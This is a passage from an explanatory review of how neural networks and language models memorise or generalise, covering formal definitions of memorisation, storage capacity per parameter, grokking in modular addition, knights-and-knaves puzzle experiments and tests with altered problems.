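The formula comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, who used it for classification, where a learner assigns a label to each input. For example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, in a training set S,

mem(i) = P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S) − P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S without i)

where h is the trained classifier. A label is memorised if the classifier gets it right but probably wouldn't have without that example. This may look like a fault in the learner, but Feldman argues that the lowest possible error on new data can require it.

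The argument assumes that each class is a mixture of many kinds of example, and that the frequencies of these kinds have a long tail, meaning that a few kinds are common and the many rare ones together make up a substantial part of the data. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from different angles and in different settings. The argument also assumes that the learner can't predict the label for some kinds until it has seen an example of them.

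Suppose one kind of photograph appears only once among n training examples. If that kind makes up about 1/n of all photographs, storing the example's label will help the learner label others like it. If the example is an outlier that will almost never come up again, storing its label is useless but does little harm. The learner cannot tell from one example which case applies, so the best policy is to store the label in both. The same applies to an example that may be mislabelled, provided its given label is still the most likely one.

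Feldman calculates how much error a learner adds by not memorising examples that are the only one of their kind in the training set. Each such example that the learner gets wrong adds at least τ₁ to its expected error on new data, where τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind that appears exactly once in the training set. With 50,000 kinds, 50,000 examples and frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, where n is the number of training examples, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that guessed their labels from ten equally common classes would get nine in ten of them wrong, which would add at least 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to its expected error. This is a large increase, since the best achievable error in this case is about 15%.

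If no kinds of example had frequencies near 1/n, a model would lose very little accuracy by not memorising. Memorisation is also unnecessary when other examples determine the answer, as in addition. Feldman points to image classifiers trained with strict privacy guarantees, which prevent them from memorising individual labels. One such method reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% without privacy. That fits the theory, but private training also adds noise, which could lower accuracy for other reasons. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to check the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts that work and studies of images as support, but notes that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail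 Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples may also let a model combine them.

If Feldman is right about the data, a learner can succeed on an unseen photograph because it memorised the only earlier photograph of that species. Memorisation in this sense is then one way a system generalises.

### Prompts shorter than the passage

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a training passage as memorised if some prompt shorter than the passage makes the model output it exactly. For a passage y and the shortest such prompt x*, the compression ratio is

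ACR(y) = (number of tokens in y) / (number of tokens in x*)

and y is memorised if the ratio is greater than 1. If five tokens are enough to elicit a 20-token quotation, the ratio is 4. The prompt need not make sense. A search program starts with five random tokens and adjusts them until the model produces the passage, then tries again with one token fewer. If it fails, it tries with five more. It may miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio could be higher than the one it finds.

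This definition is harder to evade than one based on verbatim extraction. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a model on questions about invented authors, then trained it further to make it forget some of the answers. After 16 steps, it could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but short prompts could still elicit a considerable share of them.

They also checked for false alarms using Pythia models. They never found a shorter prompt for random strings or for news sentences published after the models were trained, while one model had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations. Cooper and colleagues later found a false alarm with a different model, Llama 2 13B. The method produced a shorter prompt for a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model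 was trained.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each prompt token can carry up to 15 bits of information. A 20-token English sentence contains roughly 80 bits, at about one bit per character, so six well-chosen tokens could in principle specify it even if the model has never seen it. A ratio slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence unless similar unseen sentences fail the same test, but a ratio of 50 is much harder to explain away.

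A model can also produce a long output from a short prompt by following a rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention the prompt "count from 1 to 1000", which gives a very high ratio of output length to prompt length although the model needs no stored copy of the list. They leave such cases aside because they are concerned with copyright in creative works.

### Counting bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure how much information about a particular text a model contains. They split this into generalisation, which is knowledge of the process that produces such texts, and unintended memorisation, which is everything else. With a reference model θ to represent general knowledge, the unintended memorisation of a text x in a trained model m is

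mem(x) = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, m)

where H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x for someone who has the listed models. Nobody can calculate the shortest description exactly, so Morris and colleagues estimate it from probabilities. A text with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits, and when both models are available they use the higher of the two probabilities.

For example, a random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits to describe. If the reference model has no information about the number and the trained model gives it a probability of one half, describing it with the trained model takes only 1 bit, so the unintended memorisation is about 32 bits.

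Morris and colleagues also discuss a training example that gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A language model should be able to do simple mathematics, so they don't want this example to count as unintended memorisation. Relative to a reference model that can calculate the number, the example's unintended memorisation is close to zero. It would also be close to zero if the trained model had stored all 31 digits by rote. In the same way, System A's list of sums contains no unintended memorisation relative to a reference model that can add, even though System A is a lookup table.

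Morris and colleagues argue that extraction alone does not prove memorisation. They trained models on carefully deduplicated 64-token pieces of web text. As the training sets grew, the share of training pieces they could extract fell until it almost equalled the share for unseen pieces, and they attributed all the remaining extraction to generalisation. Cooper and colleagues object that supposedly unseen text may contain near-copies of training text, and that a negative result with one procedure does not discredit others. The two findings are compatible in any case, because the rates for seen and unseen text were almost the same in Morris and colleagues' experiment but clearly differed in Cooper and colleagues' experiment.

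### How much a transformer can store

Morris and colleagues measured a model's total capacity using random data, which have no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added sequences, the amount the model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can store about 5,100 sequences. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

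These models had at most 20 million parameters. If the figure also holds for the 8-billion-weight model in Nikankin and colleagues' study of arithmetic, that model can store about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, less than a quarter of the space its weights take up. A complete table of sums for numbers below a million would then be about 700 times too large for the model, rather than 160 times.

However, the figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter with random sequences of 100 zeros and ones, some of which the models saw much more often than others. It counted a sequence as memorised once a model predicted 90% of its digits correctly.

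Nguyen and colleagues also found that models get better at memorising with practice. When they replaced all the sequences halfway through training, accuracy fell to chance but then recovered much faster than it had first risen. Their largest one-layer model learned some of the new sequences after seeing them once. The data had no pattern, so the model can only have improved at storing and retrieving. Learning a new item from one example therefore does not by itself show that a model has understood anything.

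Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, appear at first to contradict the steady growth in these studies. They generated up to 49,920 random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn them all. The width it needed (the number of values it uses to represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A width of 19 was enough for the largest set. That transformer had 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table, which stores a list of values for each token.

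Those facts contain about 700,000 bits, or more than 150 for each of the 4,617 parameters, which is more than they can hold. Most of the capacity must come from the embedding table, which had about 316,000 parameters because every subject had its own token. Counting all the parameters, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for sets of 1,560 facts or more. This is close to an earlier estimate they cite of 2 bits, which fell to 1 bit when the models saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. It also agrees with the theory in Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), which gives a lower bound, in an idealised setting, of the order of F log F parameters for F facts, so the parameters needed per fact grow slowly with the number of facts.

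Patterns in the data reduce the storage a model needs. In one of Basareh and colleagues' datasets, every relation worked in both directions, so if one person was another's sibling, the reverse was also true. Large enough sets of these facts fitted into narrower models than random facts did, but this advantage disappeared without a thorough search for good training settings. When a model fails to use a pattern, the cause may therefore be its training rather than a limit of the network.

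### Five cases

The definitions disagree even about simple examples. Suppose that a model trained on ordinary web text gets all of the following right:

- the text of a standard software licence that appears in thousands of files
- the last word of "Paris is the capital of France"
- the product 7 × 8 = 56
- the plural "children"
- the answer, A, B, C or D, to an exam question that had leaked into one training document.

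The verdicts below follow from the definitions and are not measurements. They assume that each of the last four answers is a single token.

| | Verbatim extraction, compared with unseen text | Counterfactual memorisation | Adversarial compression | Unintended memorisation in bits | Direct mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence text | Yes | Almost none | Yes | Depends on the reference model | Yes |
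| Capital of France | Too short to tell | Almost none | No | About 0 | Yes |
| 7 × 8 = 56 | Too short to tell | Almost none | No | About 0 | Depends on the model |
| "children" | Too short to tell | Almost none | No | About 0 | Yes |
| Leaked answer | Too short to tell | High if the model fails without the document | No | Up to 2 | Depends on the model |

The licence is the clearest case of verbatim storage, since no rule generates its exact wording and a few tokens are enough to elicit hundreds. Its counterfactual score is still almost zero, because a model trained without one copy would still have been trained on thousands of others. The number of bits counted as memorised depends on what the reference model treats as general knowledge. A reference model trained on the licence already predicts its wording, so the trained model adds nothing. The same text could count for hundreds of bits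 if the licence was absent from the reference model's training data.

The capital, the product and the plural don't count as memorised under any of the first four definitions, but for different reasons. One token is too little for an extraction test, because models can often guess the next word of sentences they haven't seen. A one-token answer cannot meet the compression definition, since the shortest possible prompt is also one token and the ratio of answer length to prompt length cannot exceed 1. The whole sentence about Paris might meet it if a shorter prompt elicited the sentence. The other two definitions exclude all three answers as common knowledge, because other documents or the reference model also supply them.

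A model that correctly names a country's capital or gives "children" as the plural of "child" must have stored the answer, because no rule leads to it. For 7 × 8, it could produce 56 either from a stored multiplication table or by adding 7 eight times. Removing one document from the training data would not show how the model reached any of these answers. Removing every example of 7 × 8 might, because a model with a method for multiplying could still answer correctly, while one that only had a table would fail.

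For the leaked question, the results depend on how well the model would have done without the document. If it could only guess, its chance of a right answer would be 25%. If the document raises this to 100%, the counterfactual score for the answer is 0.75, and the unintended memorisation is 2 bits relative to a reference model that also guesses. If the model would have been right 90% of the time anyway, the figures are 0.1 and about 0.15 bits, provided the reference model does equally well.

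Even a score of 0.75 does not prove that the model recalled the letter. If the document also contained a worked solution, the model may have learned a method from it and applied it to the question. Its success would then depend on that one document, as the counterfactual definition requires, but it would not have used a direct mapping. A model that could have solved the question without the document may also have recalled the answer, and its counterfactual score would still be low.

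## Experiments that control what a model is trained on

Most of the definitions in the last section depend on knowing what a model was trained on, which outsiders can rarely find out for large models. In a controlled experiment, researchers build the training data themselves. They can assign labels at random, so that a network that reproduces the labels must have stored them. They can also test a network on a puzzle they kept out of the data, knowing that it cannot have stored the answer.

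### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, randomly labelled a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. A photograph of a cat might be labelled "ship", and no other photograph would help a network predict that label. One network, with about 1.6 million weights, still learned all 50,000 labels, but it classified only 9.78% of new photographs correctly, about what guessing would give. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on the true labels with the same settings, it again learned every training label, and it classified 85.75% of new photographs correctly.

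Networks took only somewhat longer to learn random labels than true ones, and they could also learn labels for images of pure noise. A network learned 95.2% of the random labels in a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, although Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the training settings for the task. When they randomised only some of the labels in the smaller collection, the networks learned both the true and the random labels, and accuracy on new photographs fell gradually as the share of random labels grew.

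Because the network fitted the random training labels, its design and training cannot have kept it too simple to memorise, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains. Such a limit had been a common explanation of why networks generalise. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 photographs of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 weights, and their network had 16 times as many. Weight decay, a common safeguard that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, did not explain the generalisation either, since adding it to training on the true labels raised accuracy on new photographs only from 85.75% to 86.03%.

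A network that can store 50,000 arbitrary labels does not necessarily store the true labels in the same way. It cannot be relying only on a stored list of whole images, because it also succeeds on new photographs, but it might still work by storing smaller pieces of images.

### A network made of small tables

*Learning and Memorization* (Chatterjee, 2018) tested how well a system could generalise if it could only memorise. The task was to classify images of handwritten digits, each made of 784 black or white pixels, as either 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. A single lookup table with a row for every possible image would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, and the 60,000 training images would leave almost all of them empty.

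Chatterjee instead built layers of small tables, which are trained only by counting. Each table in the first layer reads eight pixels chosen at random, so it has 2⁸ = 256 rows, one for each pattern those pixels can form. Each row records how many training images with that pattern show a low digit and how many show a high one, and the table returns the more common answer. If a pattern occurs in 300 images of low digits and 100 of high digits, the table returns "low". Each table in the next layer reads the outputs of eight tables in the previous layer and is filled in the same way. After five layers of 1,024 tables each, a single table gives the final answer.

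The average table in the first layer was right on 61% of the training images, and the average table in the fifth layer was right on 88%. The whole network was right on 89% of the training images and 87% of 10,000 new ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the tables clearly generalised, though an ordinary image network did better, reaching 98% on the new images.

How well they did so depended on the size of the tables. In the results below, the average number of images per row is 60,000 divided by the number of rows.

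| Inputs per table | Rows per table | Average training images per row | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on training images with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 234 | 89% | 87% | 60% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 15 | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 3.7 | 100% | 83% | 92% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.9 | 100% | 66% | 98% |

With 256 rows, each row draws on many training images, so a new image will usually show a pattern that occurred often in training. With 65,536 rows, many patterns occur once or never. System B could fill its table of last digits because each row of that table also had many training examples.

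Chatterjee calls this memorisation because of how the network learns, not how it produces an answer. Each table directly maps patterns that many images share to an output, which later tables use as an intermediate result. The network as a whole therefore does not map images directly to answers.

The tables also fitted true labels more easily than random ones. With four inputs each, they fitted 81% of the true labels, but they needed twelve to fit 82% of the random ones. Chatterjee's network uses the same counting procedure in both cases, so the similar difference seen in neural networks does not by itself show that they do something other than memorise when the labels are true.

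### Grokking, or a table that gives way to a method

Arithmetic with remainders is a useful test because researchers know the rule and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a network can fit the training examples with either a table or the rule. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 47 + 38 gives 85, and 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. They trained it on 30% of them, about 3,830, for 40,000 passes through the training data (epochs).

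The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on most of the held-back pairs. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, a pattern known as grokking.

By the end, the network was adding with trigonometry. It treats the numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by adding angles:

1. For each number a, it looks up cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give the position of a at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called the frequency. It does the same for b.
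2. It combines these values to get the position of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). Since 113 steps always make a whole number of turns, 150 lands in the same place as 37, and the remainder takes care of itself.
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This equals 1 for the right answer and is smaller for all the others.
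4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

One frequency would be enough to identify the right answer if the network's arithmetic were exact, but some wrong answers would score almost as high. For 47 + 38 at frequency 14, the right answer, 85, scores 1, while 77 and 93 each score 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, 85 scores 5, while 77 and 93 each score about 1.4.

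This is a method in the sense used so far. All pairs with the same sum share the intermediate results cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which the network needs to score every possible answer. Like column addition, the method starts from a table, here the sines and cosines for 113 numbers.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network's output. The network's predictions became much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies, but removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%.

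They then used the same idea to follow the network through training. At each stage, they calculated the loss on the training pairs with the five frequencies removed, which shows how well the network does without the method. They also calculated the loss with only the five frequencies kept, which shows how well the method works alone.

| Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on held-back pairs | Training loss without the five frequencies | Loss with only the five frequencies |
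|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

In the first 1,400 epochs, the network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies, so it must have stored them in some other way. Over the next 8,000 epochs, its weights contained both these stored answers and the trigonometric method. The network relied more and more on the method to answer the same pairs, although neither of the ordinary losses changed.

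The method did not help much on held-back pairs at first because the stored answers interfered with it. Both favour the same answer on a training pair, but on a new pair the method favours the right answer while the stored answers add what *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes as noise. Performance on held-back pairs improved suddenly when weight decay removed the stored answers, because the method could fit the training pairs with smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked this task without weight decay or a similar pressure, and the delay disappeared with enough training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise explains the stages of grokking as a competition between reducing the loss and keeping the weights small.

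A test on held-out data at epoch 9,000 would have suggested that the network had only memorised, even though the method was largely in place. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found something similar in simpler networks without a transformer's attention mechanism. The right algorithm was already substantially present while the network appeared only to memorise, and grokking refined it. The boundary between the first two stages is therefore less clear than it appears in the table.

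Analysts can also miss a method by describing a network in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that networks doing multiplication with remainders turn it into addition. They had seemed to lack a simple method because they appeared to use every frequency at once. For example, when the remainders come from dividing by 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 4 = 3⁴ and 1 = 3⁶. To multiply 2 by 4, one adds the exponents 2 and 4 to get 3⁶, which is 1. When the analyst describes each number by its exponent, only a few clear frequencies appear. The Google DeepMind team's point about shorter descriptions of tables also applies here.

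The size of a circuit is not a reliable guide to how a network gets its answers either. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with different learning rules did the same periodic calculation with anything from a small group of neurons to nearly the whole network. A finished circuit could even be spread across more neurons without changing test accuracy.

Generalising can also come before memorising. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* reports this order in small transformers trained on invented grammars. From the start, they improved on familiar and held-out sequences together. The smallest of three models then stayed close to the performance that knowing the grammar would allow. The largest later memorised the familiar sequences and became much worse on held-out ones. A network can therefore lose a regularity it has learned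 if it trains for too long on the same examples.

### Knights and knaves

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies memorisation in pretrained language models using puzzles in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Anna says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ben were a knight, both would be knights, but then Anna's statement would be a lie. So Ben is a knave, and Anna is a knight because her statement is true. In general, a solution must make each person a knight exactly when that person's statement is true.

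Xie and colleagues wrote a program that can generate any number of such puzzles. It builds random statements from "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if", and searches for puzzles with a solution. It can also write out the steps of a solution. It can change a puzzle's logic by replacing a statement or part of one, which always gives the puzzle a different solution. It can also change the wording, for example by giving people unusual names or reordering the statements. There are about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles of the kind they used, and around 30% of these have exactly one solution, so there is practically no chance that a test puzzle will appear in the training data by accident.

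They then fine-tuned two models, or trained them further on chosen examples. The models were Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT4o-mini. The training set had 200 puzzles with two people and 1,000 for each number of people from three to eight. They trained Llama3-8B on its puzzles 50 times over and GPT4o-mini five times. They trained some versions on only the questions and answers, and others on the solution steps as well.

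To measure memorisation, Xie and colleagues defined a score called LiMem:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change to them. If a model solves 90 out of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change, its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency ratio is 60/90, so its score is 0.9 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.30. This is the share of all the puzzles that the model solved at first and then got wrong. A model that solves nothing scores 0, and so does a model that solves every puzzle in both versions, so the score is only informative alongside the accuracy.

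A model that has stored nothing can also score above zero if it is unreliable. Suppose it solves any puzzle of a certain type with probability q, whether or not it has seen the puzzle before. Its expected score for a single change is then q × (1 − q). At 90% accuracy this is 0.09, so a score of 0.30 would be good evidence of memorisation. At 50% accuracy the expected score reaches its maximum of 0.25.

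On eight-person training puzzles, the scores reached about 50%, which is too high to be explained by unreliability alone. Scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on test puzzles, and changes to the logic did more damage than most changes to the wording. One change of wording, which stated that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, made the models get almost everything wrong, and the score for Llama3-8B was about 80%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate the word "knight" with honesty. If so, this result does not show that the models had stored particular puzzles.

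Accuracy on new puzzles rose during the same training. Models fine-tuned on puzzles with a given number of people generally got better at puzzles with other numbers too. After GPT4o-mini was trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no steps, it solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. Random guessing would label all eight people correctly once in 256 attempts. Memorising the training puzzles cannot explain this improvement, because 10,000 is a negligible share of the possible puzzles. The model must have learned a procedure or a set of heuristics that carries over to new puzzles.

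Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose even though the model failed a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved once they were changed. This is possible because the model was solving many more training puzzles. If a model first solves 40% of them and fails half of those once they are changed, it scores 0.20. If it later solves 90% and fails a third of those once they are changed, it scores 0.30, even though its answers have become more robust.

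Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned models on puzzles whose answers were all wrong, with at least one person in each puzzle given the wrong label. Llama3-8B still improved on new puzzles, but GPT4o-mini improved only when at most half of the answers were wrong. Xie and colleagues suggest that Llama3-8B learned from the people whose labels were still right. However, they chose the number of wrong labels in each puzzle at random, from one up to the number of people. If each number was equally likely, fewer than half of all the labels were right, and these alone seem unlikely to have taught the model the rule. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how to set out an answer.

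The researchers found no clear rule for which puzzles a model would memorise. A classifier that used the text of the puzzles, the solution steps and the model's responses could partly predict which solved puzzles the model would still solve after they were changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63 for GPT4o-mini fine-tuned on answers and 0.79 for the version also fine-tuned on the steps.

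Memorisation can increase without generalisation improving. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) planted 50 questions from each of five tests in the training data of several models and kept the remaining questions out. They changed the loss to push the models, to varying degrees, towards greater confidence in their training text. As this push got stronger, accuracy on the planted questions rose for every model and every test, but accuracy on the other questions stayed about the same. The result probably differs from that of the knights and knaves puzzles because those puzzles all follow one rule, so practice on some can help with others, whereas the answer to one question about science or everyday life is often little help with the next.

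### Wrong answers built on right ones

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, looked inside networks that had learned a rule and some exceptions to it. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers and gave 5% of the sums an answer in which every digit was wrong. In one example, 3012 + 2473 is labelled 7143 instead of 5485. No rule leads to 7143, so the network can only store it.

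The network first learned to add. By step 4,000 it gave the true sum for almost all the mislabelled examples, although its training data contained only wrong answers for them. After step 5,000 it began to give the wrong labels instead. By the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

Even then, the model still calculated the true sums. Du and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to an earlier layer to see which answer that layer favours. For the mislabelled examples, an intermediate layer favoured the true first digit about 50% of the time and the wrong one about 10% of the time. The next layer favoured the wrong digit in almost every case.

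A second task tested whether the stored answers depend on the calculation. The network learned facts such as who Adam's mentor is and whom that mentor has a crush on, and then had to name the crush of Adam's mentor. It has to identify the mentor to work out the answer, but it shouldn't need the mentor to recall a wrong answer stored for the whole question. Yet when Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the network's internal states, it also became worse at recalling wrong answers, although the drop was smaller than for right ones.

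Du and colleagues traced the addition network's wrong answers to small changes in neurons that also helped with ordinary sums. One neuron was normally active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3536 + 4028, which equals 7564 but was labelled 6108, its activity dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. They call this an outlier heuristic, because it makes an exception to the kind of heuristic that Nikankin and colleagues found in larger models. When they reset such neurons to their activity from before the network had memorised anything, the network lost many of the wrong answers but could still add.

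This case is hard to classify as either memorising or calculating. The label 6108 is memorised by every definition based on training data, because the network would never give it without being trained on it. But the network reaches it partly through intermediate results that it also uses for other sums, so the mapping from input to output is not strictly direct.

Du and colleagues go further and conclude that the network has no lookup mechanism for the wrong answers. They reason that a lookup should fail if any part of its key is missing, but disabling the parts of the network that read certain digits damaged recall only moderately. This rules out a lookup that needs an exact match, but not one that tolerates missing digits, because the remaining six digits of two four-digit numbers would nearly always be enough to identify one of 2,000 stored examples.

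Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported a sharper separation between memorisation and generalisation in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*. They trained models to add four numbers, but to output a meaningless code whenever the last two were one of ten special pairs, such as 91 and 497. Some neurons behaved differently depending on whether the model gave the code or the sum. Adjusting these neurons switched GPT-2 from the code to the sum in 70.3% of cases, and from the sum to the code in 67.6%.

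The two results are compatible because separate neurons could select between answers that the same circuit helps to produce. The tasks also differ, since each of Du and colleagues' wrong answers applies to only one sum, whereas the code for 91 and 497 applies whatever the other two numbers are, including numbers that never appeared with that pair in training. Huang and colleagues call this memorisation, but it is a direct mapping that generalises, like the checkerboard classifier's link from a cluster to a colour.

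### Stored facts that form a map

In the experiments so far, networks generalised because they learned a rule that the examples followed. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) found that a network can also draw new conclusions from arbitrary facts because of how it stores them (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*).

The facts describe a star-shaped network, with many arms of equal length leading out from a centre and an arbitrary name for every point. The model learns which points are neighbours, one pair at a time. For some arms, it also learns to name the first point when given the one at the tip. It is then tested on the remaining arms.

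A model using a lookup table of neighbours would have to trace the arm from its tip to the centre, one neighbour at a time, before writing anything. Such chains of lookups are very hard to learn from the final answer alone, because a nearly correct chain gives no better result than a completely wrong one. Yet the models named the right point for arms they had never practised, in some cases with 100% accuracy, on stars with up to 50,000 points.

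Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain this by contrasting two kinds of memory. In associative memory, each item u has an arbitrary list of numbers Φ(u), and a separate table W records which items belong together. The strength of the link between u and v is

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

which is high only if the two were neighbours in training. In geometric memory, there is no separate table, and the strength of the link depends on the lists themselves:

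Φ(u) · Φ(v)

This product is large when the two lists point in similar directions. Training gives points on the same arm similar lists, even if the points were never neighbours. Suppose the tip of one arm has the list (1, 0.1), the first point of the same arm has (0.9, 0.2), and the first point of another arm has (0.1, 0.9). The product is 0.92 for the points on the same arm and 0.19 for those on different arms. To find the start of an arm, the model only needs to compare the tip with the points around the centre, which takes one step however long the arm is.

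The researchers found this arrangement inside the models even when the training data contained only pairs of neighbours, so the models were not forming maps just because the task with the tips rewarded it. A lack of space does not explain the maps either, because the same kinds of model could store small stars associatively when the researchers kept the lists fixed. Associative memory was also much quicker to learn. In one small example, it appeared after two training steps, while the map took about 100. The researchers do not yet know why the models end up with the map, although a simpler model offers some clues.

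These facts don't fit easily into the Google DeepMind team's contrast between memorisation and generalisation. A learner that knows one point's neighbour can infer almost nothing about the neighbours of other points, so learning the pairs looks like pure memorisation. But the pairs together determine which points lie on the same arm, and the model can use that to answer questions it has never seen. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe retrieval from geometric memory as approximate, and warn that it may lead a model to connect things that have no real connection. Their evidence for reasoning from geometric memory comes from artificial tasks, and they note that results in natural language have been mixed.

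### From small models to large ones

A small network trained on one task usually has one method worth finding. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse a single layer that only did addition, and their measurements depend on knowing which five frequencies matter. A large language model has many circuits for many tasks, and for most of them nobody knows in advance what method to look for. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models may behave differently from theirs, and that a network would eventually stop generalising if much more than 5% of its labels were wrong.

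Fine-tuning experiments use larger models but allow less control over everything the models were trained on. Xie and colleagues knew exactly which puzzles they had added, but not everything Llama3-8B and GPT4o-mini had read before. Knights and knaves puzzles have been in print for decades, so both models may have seen many of them, along with explanations. Fine-tuning may have brought out a skill the models already partly had. The conclusion that they solved new puzzles without having stored them still holds, but it is uncertain how much they learned from 1,000 answers.

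Small models are also trained on the same data unusually often. Nanda and colleagues' network went through the same 3,830 pairs thousands of times, whereas a large model may encounter a passage only a few times among billions of others. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines how memorisation develops under those conditions in the Pythia models, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. In the one-billion-parameter model, passages that it would eventually memorise already stood out after 256 training steps if they occurred more than five times in the data, and after 1,000 steps if they were rarer, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model predicted over 80% of the tokens in these passages correctly, almost twice the rate for comparable passages that it never memorised.

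The model's score on a test of basic grammar stopped rising quickly at about the same time. Memorisation and basic generalisation therefore overlapped. There was no long delay between them, as there is in grokking, and no clear switch from learning true sums to learning wrong labels, as there was in *Reason to Rote*. Eichin and colleagues studied only 32 passages of each kind, and grammar is just one of the regularities a language model learns. The model may have learned others, such as arithmetic, much earlier or later than it memorised the passages.

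## Tests with altered versions of familiar problems

Researchers can test a model for memorisation without seeing its training data or weights. They make a small change, or perturbation, to a problem that was probably in the training data, so that the familiar answer is now wrong. A model that recalls the familiar answer will still give it, while a model that works the answer out should give the new one. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) pairs this with the reverse test, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Paraphrasing should make no difference to a model that works the answer out, but a model that stored the answer under the original wording may fail.

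The LiMem score for knights and knaves puzzles uses the same idea, but Xie and colleagues trained their models on the original puzzles, so they knew the models had seen them. With famous problems, researchers usually have to assume this.

### New rules for old tasks

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, took 11 tasks that models did well and changed a rule that people normally take for granted. It calls the altered versions counterfactual tasks, a term unrelated to counterfactual memorisation. One task was adding two-digit numbers in a base other than ten. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. To add 47 and 38 in base 9, we add 7 and 8 to get fifteen, which is one nine and six, so we write 6 and carry 1. Then 4, 3 and the carried 1 make 8, so the answer is 86. A model that recalls the ordinary sum will answer 85.

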